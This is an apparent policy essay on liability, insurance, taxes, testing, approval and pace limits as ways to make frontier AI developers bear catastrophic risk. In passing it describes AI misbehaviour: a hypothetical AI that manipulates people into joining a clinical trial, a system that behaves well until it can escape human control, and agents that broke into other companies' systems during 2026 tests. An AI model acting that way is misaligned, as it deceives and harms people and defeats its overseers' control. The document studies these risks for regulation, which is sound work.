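Unlike a law that requires a safety test before any accident, liability applies after the harm, when a court orders whoever caused it to pay the victims. The prospect of paying gives a company a reason to take care in advance. If courts could always make developers pay the full cost of their carelessness, developers could choose their own precautions and officials would not need to choose for them.

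### Negligence and strict liability

Either strict liability or a negligence rule can lead an injurer who could afford the damages to take the best level of care, but *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that courts need different information to apply them. Under a negligence rule, where only careless injurers pay, the court has to work out how much care would have been best and how much the injurer took. Under strict liability, it needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

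A negligence rule also does little to discourage activities that stay dangerous even when people carry them out carefully. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the best precautions cost $4.6 billion and leave $1 billion of expected harm. A developer that takes those precautions is not negligent, so it never pays for the remaining harm. It will build a model that earns $5 billion, although the model costs society $5.6 billion. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay would count the full $5.6 billion and drop the project.

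Law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects this gap to matter a great deal for AI. When a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil thinks a court would likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way.

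One objection to strict liability is that it would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. This is partly right, but developers do not collect all the benefits of their models, so a developer that paid for all the harm might abandon a few worthwhile projects.

### Liability law in late 2026

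Weil considers negligence the only route to compensation currently clearly open to most victims of AI in the United States. A developer may be negligent even if it follows industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly find a developer at fault for failing to isolate a test computer from the internet, even if its rivals had also failed to do so.

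Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to frontier developers. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), some of the earliest test cases date from November 2025, when seven families sued developers, alleging that the companies' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Those cases concern harm to people who used the product, so rulings in them will not establish what a developer would owe to millions of people who had not used its product.

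The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its revised directive on defective products covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, but only for harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A business that lost a week's trade because of someone else's AI agent could not claim under it.

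In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) doubt that existing liability law is enough. They argue that courts are slow and ill-equipped for the subject, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so no expert investigates what went wrong.

### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out a standard way for economists to decide between liability and regulation. The choice depends on whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

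One argument for liability is that developers know far more than officials about what their models can do and which safeguards work. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use that knowledge without waiting for instructions. Rules also go out of date, as fixed computing thresholds do. But developers misjudge their models too, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest, so their advantage is smaller than it looks. When nobody understands a risk well, liability leaves the decision about precautions to the developer, which has the most to gain from being optimistic.

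Regulation has an advantage over liability when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay, because a company can comply with a testing rule however little it owns. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares Hurricane Katrina with the coronavirus pandemic. Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which the richest technology companies might be able to pay. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no company could pay. As the earlier calculations showed, a developer ignores any harm beyond the most it could lose.

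Victims also cannot sue if they never discover a break-in or cannot tell whose model was responsible. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the 2026 break-ins only through outside research and disclosures by AI companies, the businesses the agents breached, and government evaluators. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

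Courts can correct for this in principle by raising damages. If an injurer is held liable for only a fraction *q* of the harms it causes, setting damages at 1/*q* times the harm restores the right incentive. With *q* at 30%, a developer that did $3 billion of harm would owe $10 billion. But a developer that did $100 billion of harm would owe $333 billion, which few companies could pay, so the correction fails for the largest harms.

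Misuse makes causation even harder to prove. After an engineered epidemic, the victims would have to show that the attacker used a particular model and that its help made a difference. *Catastrophic Liability* offers a partial answer from nuclear law, which holds a plant's operator responsible for harm that an outsider causes if the operator's security was inadequate. An AI developer with weak safeguards could face the same rule. Someone would still have to connect the attack to the model, and the developer would hold most of the relevant records.

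Running costs are a reason to use liability for small harms and regulation for catastrophic ones. Shavell estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. But it spends nothing until harm occurs, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. No agency could check each of the billions of uses in which everyday errors might occur, so lawsuits are probably the cheaper remedy for those errors. To guard against catastrophes, a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, and the cost would be tiny compared with the harm at stake.

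### Damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to sue, or a developer unable to pay. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk before such a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, and the incident shows that the developer was risking something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it cannot recruit enough participants honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries are ordinary grounds for a lawsuit. But the deceit shows that the system pursued its task in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might do much greater damage.

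The size of the award depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% probability and would do $10 trillion of harm, and developers cause 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. The developer can then expect ten near misses. If it pays $10 billion in punitive damages for each, it expects to pay $100 billion in total, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The table shows how the result changes if near misses are rarer, assuming a court can collect at most $20 billion each time, roughly the limit of commercial insurance.

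| Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed for each near miss | Largest catastrophe that $20 billion awards can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $20 trillion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $200 billion |

With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the developer expects to pay $2 billion for a risk that costs other people $100 billion. No plausible ratio of near misses to extinctions would make the developer pay for the full risk of extinction. Even at $1 million a life, covering eight billion deaths would require 400,000 near misses per extinction.

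A court would also have to estimate the ratio. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of the 2026 break-in, but the court would have to decide what larger disaster the break-in revealed and how likely that disaster was. Forecasters disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of more than a thousand, so the award would depend on which forecast the court accepted. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A break-in that did $5 million of damage could hardly support an award of $10 billion unless Congress created a separate penalty.

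Heavy damages might also encourage developers to hide problems instead of fixing them. A company can avoid near misses by making its models safer, but it can also train away only the visible failures, or stop volunteering information about its accidents. Weil recognises part of this problem, noting that a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. He asks researchers to develop better methods of estimating the uninsurable risk. Although he calls liability the best tool for most AI policy problems, he accepts that governments may need to approve models before release, as they approve drugs, if warnings turn out to be rare.

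### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would raise the amount that victims can collect. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated by a formula from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers. When one fails, its surviving competitors help pay its claims.

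Joint liability could weaken each developer's own care, because others would pay part of the damages. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money first. Suppose four developers each have $200 billion at stake in the $10 trillion example. The one that causes the catastrophe still stands to lose its full $200 billion, so it would still choose to spend $690 million on precaution and leave a risk of 0.5%. Sharing the remaining damages neither reduces nor increases its care.

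Any improvement has to come from the other three firms, which now have $600 billion to lose from their rival's carelessness. If all four could inspect one another and negotiate at no cost, they would act like one firm with $800 billion at stake. They would spend $2.1 billion on the developer's precautions and reduce its risk to 0.125%, a quarter of the previous risk but still more than twelve times the social optimum.

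Real rivals would fall short of that, because each would gain by letting the others inspect, and none wants a competitor's engineers reading its files. Friedman expects companies to overcome this with safety agreements, shared audits and joint insurance, and suggests that the law exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. He also argues that if joint liability did make one company reckless, its rivals would watch it more closely. But watching helps only if the rivals can make that company change, and the proposal lets them do that only by agreement.

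The formula is also weak because computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size, and a developer could double its spending on security without changing any of them. A better formula would need someone to assess each company's safeguards. Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company fails, in case its collapse would interrupt valuable safety work. But if rivals paid everything beyond the first $50 billion, a developer in the example would spend nothing on precaution, because the first dollar it spent would save it only 50 cents.

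### When insurers reduce harm

Compulsory insurance turns a rare and distant loss into a yearly premium. If an insurer can observe how careful its client is and sets the premium equal to expected damages, the client saves a dollar of premium for every dollar of expected damages it prevents. If the insurer cannot observe care, insurance makes the client less careful because someone else now pays for accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard.

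Trout uses studies of pollution insurance to judge when an insurer's supervision outweighs moral hazard. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to help little and may increase it, but insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm. He concludes that insurers do the most good when they cover a few big companies against rare and very large losses. An insurer with more than about $100 million at stake in one policy has good reason to send in its own inspectors. A specialised insurer does better than a general one, and a sole insurer can pay for safety research without losing the benefit to competitors.

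Trout also favours clear and strict liability, because an insurer can lower its payouts by helping its client avoid blame instead of helping it prevent accidents. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging information out of court. Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness matters less, so insurers have less reason to hide it.

A useful mandate would therefore apply only to frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks. Trout suggests coverage of at least $2 billion per developer, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because Google and Microsoft could then insure themselves and change nothing.

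Few insurers want to cover frontier AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns of the consequences for companies that want to use AI. From his conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the coverage amount for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million in coverage. A law that required coverage nobody sold would amount to a ban on frontier AI. Trout proposes that the government press developers to form their own insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the coverage jointly if the developers do not.

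Even a successful insurance mandate would put a price on only a small part of the danger. If a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, its expected cost is $100 billion, but a $2 billion policy has an expected payout of $20 million. Most of the mandate's benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions for coverage.

Insurers' record with nuclear power suggests that they can judge a danger that has produced almost no claims. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, whereas an official report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers closer to the truth, although the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have helped them. Insurers did worse with terrorism, which they had included in ordinary policies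 at no extra charge before the attacks of September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Trout infers that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know it exists, but fail when they have not thought of it.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes an exercise for severe AI risks similar to one the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the field to estimate what it would cost them. AI Frontiers describes the 2026 scenario, which includes a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over several data centres. A similar exercise for AI would show insurers how much they could lose in a given disaster, but a premium also depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a particular developer's safeguards reduce that risk, which are harder to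 estimate.

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but replies that they can still refuse coverage to a company that lacks specific protections, as cyber insurers do with clients that rely on passwords alone. He adds that premiums based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding too fast. The first reply is stronger, but it describes a mandatory precaution imposed by an insurer instead of a regulator.

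### An insurer that the developers own

Developers could own an insurer of this kind themselves. In a mutual, the policyholders own the company and keep any surplus. Dattani and colleagues propose a mutual for frontier AI that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three writers have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so they have a commercial interest in the spread of AI insurance.

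Insurers have long helped prevent losses. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved the city's firefighting equipment. Trout's review of the evidence also finds that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. Members know their own industry and don't want to pay for each other's carelessness.

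But Franklin's members were insuring their own houses, so they and their neighbours would suffer if the mutual set poor standards. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be outsiders with no vote in the mutual, and its members would share an interest in low premiums and lenient rules. The mutual would have no reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless liability made that harm expensive. Trout would require the mutual to hold a high financial rating, so that it could not please its members by underpricing the risk. A rating agency would check whether the mutual could pay the claims it had promised to cover, which is a much weaker test than whether its members were safe.

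A mutual with six members also cannot spread losses widely. A $20 billion payout would cost each member about $3.3 billion on average, which is enough to give them an interest in one another's security but hardly enough to make any of them give up a lead worth hundreds of billions.

The mutual would still improve on the audits that companies promised in the White House Accord, because an auditor who loses nothing when a client's model does harm has less reason to be strict. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American motor insurers, who fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety and want its ratings to be accurate because they pay for the crashes.

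### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power has combined most of these devices for decades. In the industry's early years, most American utilities would not build reactors because they could not find affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, directed claims to them and promised government money for losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the coverage. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with a shared duty much like Friedman's, under which every reactor operator must pay up to a fixed sum after a large accident at any plant.

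The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Its ratings agree reasonably well with the government regulator's reports. The pool's record is the best evidence that insurers can supervise a dangerous industry closely even when accidents are rare.

In return, operators got a limit on what they could owe. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the cap doesn't limit the harm, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. Weil considers a cap sensible only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims quickly, since it removes the incentive to prevent harm above the cap. Trout replies that a high enough cap would do little to reduce precautions, because companies probably stop adding them beyond a certain level of liability anyway. In the $10 trillion example, though, a firm with less than $100 billion at stake would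 spend nothing on safety. A cap near the limit of commercial insurance could therefore be much too low for AI, unless the company had much else to lose.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) adapts the nuclear model in three layers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. This would give the public a source of compensation, but federal reinsurance would encourage care only if the government charged careless developers more. To do that, the government would need to assess each developer's risk, and it could use the same assessment to require better safeguards.

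Congress also added nuclear insurance to regulation rather than offering it as a substitute. A government agency licenses American reactors and can shut them down, and engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how an advanced AI system might.

### Which harms liability can handle

Liability could replace most detailed rules for harms of up to about $20 billion that victims can trace to a developer. If an AI agent damages a business's systems, the business can often identify the developer, hire experts and sue. The largest developers can pay, and compulsory insurance would cover start-ups that could not. Developers would choose their own precautions and bear the cost if they chose badly. Strict liability would suit these cases better than negligence, because a victim would not have to prove what went on inside the developer's company.

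Liability is useful but unreliable for disasters that cost between $20 billion and a few hundred billion dollars. A developer with $200 billion at stake would in principle take into account the full $125 billion cost of a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. If it expected to pay after only 30% of such disasters, it would take into account $37.5 billion. Shared liability would help victims of a poorer developer, but it would not make the cause easier to prove. In this range, mandatory precautions are most valuable against misuse and other harms that a court would struggle to trace.

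Liability cannot replace mandatory precautions for harms above several hundred billion dollars. The responsible company could not pay, its rivals together could cover only part of a loss in the trillions, and insurers would cover almost none of it. Making companies pay damages for near misses could help, but only with dangers that give frequent and visible warnings.

Developers do not know in advance how large an accident will be. The same badly isolated test computer could lead to a minor break-in or a disaster, so a company that fears lawsuits over minor break-ins will also prevent some disasters. But that fear gives it no reason to guard against a failure that would first appear as a catastrophe.

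## Which precautions could the law require, and why rules rather than a tax?

Liability gives developers little reason to prevent the largest harms. Requiring certain precautions is one way for a government to correct this externality, but it could also charge developers for the risk they create or pay them to reduce it. Many economists consider a charge first because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which usually knows most about them.

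### What a tax on risk would achieve

A corrective tax charges a firm for the expected harm its activity does to others. In the example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a developer left to itself spends $690 million on precaution and leaves a risk of 0.5%. If officials could measure that risk and tax the expected harm, the developer would owe $50 billion, which is 0.5% of $10 trillion. It would save money by spending $4.6 billion on precaution, which would cut the risk to 0.01% and the tax to $1 billion. This is the socially optimal level of precaution, and officials would not need to work out how to reach it. The tax would also avoid the main weakness of liability, because the developer would pay before any disaster, while it still had the money.

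In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a government should set a price, such as a tax, and when it should fix a quantity, such as a maximum level of pollution or a minimum level of care. The choice would not matter if officials knew what care costs each firm. When they misjudge that cost, a tax leads firms to take more or less care than officials intended. A rule secures the intended level of care, but that level may be too high or too low given its cost.

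An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let *q* be the amount of care. In the first row of the table, one more unit of care prevents 50 − 4*q* of harm and costs either *q* + 10 or *q* − 10, with equal probability. In the second row, it prevents 50 − *q* of harm and costs either 4*q* + 10 or 4*q* − 10, again with equal probability. In both rows, the best amount of care is 12 if costs turn out low and 8 if they turn out high. A rule has to be a single figure, so it requires 10. The tax is set at the rate that would lead to 10 units of care at the average cost.

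| | Tax on each missing unit of care | Care under the tax if costs are low or high | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises steeply | 10 | 20 or 0 | 160 | 10 |
| Cost rises steeply | 40 | 12.5 or 7.5 | 0.6 | 10 |

In the first row, firms respond to a misjudged tax by taking twice the intended care or none, and a lack of care is very damaging. In the second row, the rising cost of care keeps firms close to the right amount even if the tax is misjudged. Governments should therefore use a rule when harm rises steeply with an error in the amount of care, and a tax when the cost of complying rises steeply. Uncertainty about the harm favours neither, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, because a government that misjudges the harm will set the tax and the rule equally badly.

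### Why nobody can name the tax base

For frontier AI, Weitzman's result depends on what officials measure. Expected harm is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. In the example, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% prevents $50 billion of expected harm, and removing the last 0.5% prevents another $50 billion. Because each percentage point of risk adds the same expected harm, a tax on the probability would do better than a limit on it.

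But officials cannot measure that probability. They can inspect a filter or check whether a test computer is isolated from the internet. A small shortfall in such precautions may do great harm. For example, security that stops every thief except the most capable one leaves a model's files open to the thief who could do most with them. The cost of isolating a computer is also modest and fairly predictable. When harm rises steeply with any shortfall and the cost of further precaution stays roughly flat, this favours a rule over a tax. The case for a rule is less clear for delay, because each further month of waiting may cost a developer more than the last.

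If a government taxed AI models on their probability of causing a catastrophe, forecasts ranging from 0.01% to 20% would imply a tax of anywhere between $1 billion and $2 trillion on the same model. Governments could more easily tax computing power, electricity or tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing tokens, points out that a company that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing would pay half as much under a tax on computing, although the tokens replaced just as much human work. That is a sensible reason to prefer a token tax if the purpose is to offset lost jobs, but neither tax would do much about catastrophes. A developer that spent another $4 billion on safeguards would owe the same under both, so it would have no more reason to spend the money than before. Permits for computing power have the same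 weakness.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* examines the choice of tax base in more detail, and its best cases involve harms from activities that are already measured. Data centres can raise electricity bills for nearby households, and one Ohio utility told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centres. Utilities record how much power a data centre draws, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to that use. Even a tax of this kind is difficult to design. Taxing the electricity a data centre uses would reward efficiency, while taxing the capacity it reserves would reward steady demand. Officials would have to decide whether a search engine counts as AI if its results later help to train a model, and whether the developer, the data centre's owner or the business that uses the model should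 pay. Companies could also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

The paper also supports taxing AI to share out its gains and to pay for oversight, and neither reason depends on measuring risk. A levy on developers' revenue would do little to make them careful, but it could pay for inspectors whom governments otherwise struggle to hire. Taxes also have a political advantage in the United States, where the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other legislation can need 60 votes. The paper treats taxation as an addition to other rules. For catastrophic risk, the strongest use of a tax is probably to fund the people who enforce a mandate.

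### Paying developers to be careful

A subsidy can in principle give a developer the same reason to take care as a tax does. It is easier to pass, since companies rarely lobby against receiving money, and it suits research whose benefits spread to everyone. But it is an expensive way to secure ordinary precautions. In the example, the last dollar spent at the best level of precaution saves the developer only two cents, so the government would have to cover 98% of the cost, or about $4.5 billion. The subsidy would also encourage too much development. It would reduce the developer's own costs and expected losses to about $110 million, so the developer would build any model that earned more than that, even though the model would cost society $5.6 billion. A developer would also have a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety work.

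Governments can refuse to buy from developers that lack certain safeguards. This needs much less new law than a mandate, and a government can ask developers to protect bystanders even when private customers would not pay for that protection. The effect depends on how much the contracts are worth. For the developer in the example, moving from its own choice of precaution to the social optimum costs $3.9 billion and reduces its expected losses by about $1 billion, so government contracts would have to bring it at least $2.9 billion in extra profit to make up the difference. A developer that sells mostly to private businesses could decline the contracts.

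### Testing, approval and liability in one model

Mandatory testing and government approval are the obvious precautions for the law to require. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines how well each works. In its model, a developer first decides how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. This "beta testing" is meant to measure harm to outsiders, not whether customers like the product. After the test, the developer releases the system or withdraws it.

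Suppose there are 99 households and one developer. Each household values its use of the system at 100, and the developer charges the full 100. Each household's use also does harm *h* to each of the 100 people. Society gains from a release only if *h* is less than 1. The developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it will release any system for which *h* is less than 100.

A regulator could test every system and approve only those for which *h* is at most 1. This would prevent every harmful release, but the developer would still build systems that are too risky. If a system passes with *h* at 0.9, the developer gains 99.1 from each user while society gains only 10. The developer will therefore spend far more on developing such systems than they are worth to society. This holds as long as expected harm still rises with a system's novelty after the regulator has rejected the worst systems.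 Mandatory testing without an approval requirement achieves less, because a developer who learns that *h* is 50 will release the system anyway.

Liability for all the harm would correct all of these decisions, but no developer can pay an unlimited amount. Guerreiro and colleagues cap the payment at the revenue the system earns. Suppose a test has shown that *h* is 50. The households' losses far exceed 100 per user, so a court would take all the revenue, and the developer would still bear its own share of the harm. That prospect is enough to make the developer withdraw the system, so the cap does not matter at this stage.

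The cap matters before the test, when the harm is still uncertain. Suppose *h* has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 50. Releasing the system immediately would cause expected harm of 500 per user, five times the system's value of 100. But the developer would pay the capped damages of 100 only one time in ten, so it expects to pay 10. It also expects to suffer harm of 5 itself, which leaves it an expected gain of 85 from releasing the system untested.

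Under a duty to test, the developer cannot release a system until it knows the harm, and liability then leads it to the right decision even with the cap. Because it will keep its profits only from systems that benefit society as a whole, it also chooses the right degree of novelty, and no official has to approve anything. The table assumes that testing the system is worthwhile.

| Policy | Right degree of novelty | Tests when it should | Releases only when it should |
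|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | No | No | No |
| Mandatory testing | No | Yes | No |
| Mandatory testing and approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liability capped at revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Mandatory testing and capped liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combination is imperfect because harmless systems have to wait for a test they did not need. Guerreiro and colleagues expect the loss to be small, since a test usually takes a small fraction of the time a product is in use. A one-month test of a model that sells for two years delays about 4% of its benefits. But frontier developers often replace their models much sooner, and a three-month test of a model that sells for nine months would delay a third of its benefits.

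#### What changes when tests are imperfect

The 2023 model assumes that a test fully reveals the harm, which no test of a frontier AI system can do. In a September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues allow some uncertainty to remain after the test. The liability cap then also distorts the decision after the test, because the developer again ignores any damages it could not pay. Testing combined with liability is therefore least reliable for the disasters that tests are most likely to miss, and a power to block release adds most for those disasters.

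The revision also describes a tax on expected harm, which the developer pays in advance. In theory this works even if the developer has limited assets, but it fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. An optimistic developer needs a higher tax than a worried one to make the same choice. If officials ask developers what they believe, every developer has a reason to claim to be worried to get the lower tax.

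*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the newest version, centers on this kind of disagreement. In it, developers tend to be more optimistic than society, and nobody else can observe their beliefs. A developer that expects no harm also expects to pay no damages, so even unlimited liability has no effect on it. The best policy has two stages. The regulator first allows a full release or limits the system to a certain number of test users, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. This policy reaches the social optimum without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. A tax could do the same only if it took all the revenue of a developer that disobeyed, which would make it effectively a rule enforced by a fine.

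The 2023 and 2024 versions find that developers who need approval still make their systems too novel, whereas the 2026 version finds that approval is enough. The findings differ because the developer in the 2026 version has already designed its system and no longer chooses how novel to make it. Frontier developers do choose what to build next, so the earlier finding describes their incentives better, but the later one is a good guide to what a regulator should do with a finished model.

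Both findings assume that somebody can reverse a release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a trial release would come too late to help. In that case, the rule in the 2026 model is simply to allow a release only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm to everyone. The findings also assume that testing is safer than release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, fits the 2026 model well. The tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems do not, because they harmed outsiders before any release. A law that requires testing therefore has to specify how securely developers must run the tests.

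### Disclosure and incident reporting

The mildest rule would require developers to tell the public or the government what they are doing. Disclosure corrects the part of the externality that comes from ignorance. Bystanders cannot sue, insurers cannot set a premium and job applicants cannot avoid a careless company if they don't know about the danger. But even accurate disclosure does not make the developer bear the cost of the risk.

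Most American law on frontier AI is at this level. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, as transparency legislation of the same kind.

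A $1 million penalty is small for a developer with billions of dollars at stake, so these laws probably work more by embarrassing developers and producing evidence than by fining them. Their definitions also leave gaps. California counts an incident as critical mainly if it involves death, injury or a sign of catastrophic risk, which helps explain why the break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported. A near miss may be the most useful warning a government receives, so a reporting law should cover it.

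Requiring disclosure also does the least damage if legislators have misjudged the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules about process, such as requiring developers to register large models with the government, often have little downside even if they use a crude threshold, while rules that forbid the release of certain models need careful analysis of costs and benefits.

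### Security standards and outside testing

Security standards go further because they require a developer to spend money. A developer has a reason to guard against theft because its model is valuable property, but it does not count the harm a thief might do to other people. It has even less reason to stop its own agents from escaping a test environment. A standard can address both theft and escape, and an inspector can check compliance without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

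The European Union's AI Act is stricter here than the American state laws. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about a $700 million safety budget.

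The Act requires evaluation but lets a developer do much of it itself. A developer may also avoid looking for a fault that a court could later hold against it, or sincerely believe its model is safer than it is. An outside tester avoids both problems if somebody other than the developer chooses and pays it. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research where it could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers.

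Either arrangement needs expertise that governments mostly lack. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a count of large AI models in which industry had built 71 on its own and governments only 2. Private testers could provide the expertise faster, but they want repeat business from developers, so a regulator would have to check their work and assign them to developers.

The European Union also offers "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision before selling them. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that authorities and each participant must agree on a plan that covers aims, timing and safeguards. In May 2026, EU legislators provisionally agreed to amend the AI Act, including a change that would let the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox. Sandboxes resemble the first stage of the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues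 recommend, but companies enter them by choice, and the most optimistic developers are the least likely to see the need for one.

### The power to block a release, and licensing

The requirements so far still allow a developer to release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. A power to block release would make the decision depend on whether the benefits exceed the harm to everyone, rather than on whether the developer's profits exceed its own expected losses.

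Neither the California law nor the New York law gives officials a veto over releases. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers do not need its approval before release. Amodei's June proposal would let the American government block or reverse a release if outside tests showed unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. He wants the law to limit the power to those areas and to protect developers from political favouritism. An official who can stop a product worth billions can ask for favours in return for allowing it. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

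Blocking a release leaves the developer free to use the model internally. A licence would cover internal use too, because a company would need permission to train or run such models at all, just as it would to operate a nuclear reactor. Licensing therefore corrects a part of the externality that care alone cannot, namely the decision to undertake an activity that stays dangerous however careful the company is. It is also the requirement most likely to protect established companies from competition, since a newcomer would have to satisfy the regulator before it had earned anything. None of the laws described here requires a licence. Amodei compares today's models to aircraft, but he expects governments may eventually have to treat the most powerful models more like nuclear materials, with tougher rules than he now proposes.

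### Limits on pace

A limit on the pace of development corrects the competitive pressure to take fewer precautions. In Gan's simulation, a rule requiring only more safety research left that pressure in place. Amodei (2026) argued for a limit in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that developers must improve their models more slowly so that the work of preventing risks has time to keep up.

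Amodei's November essay turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and a slower pace for frontier development in general. The last three go beyond his June proposal. The speed limit is the most specific because it sets a wait of 60 to 90 days. Inspectors could check this more easily than a general duty to slow down, although they would need access to a company's internal records to see which model its researchers were using.

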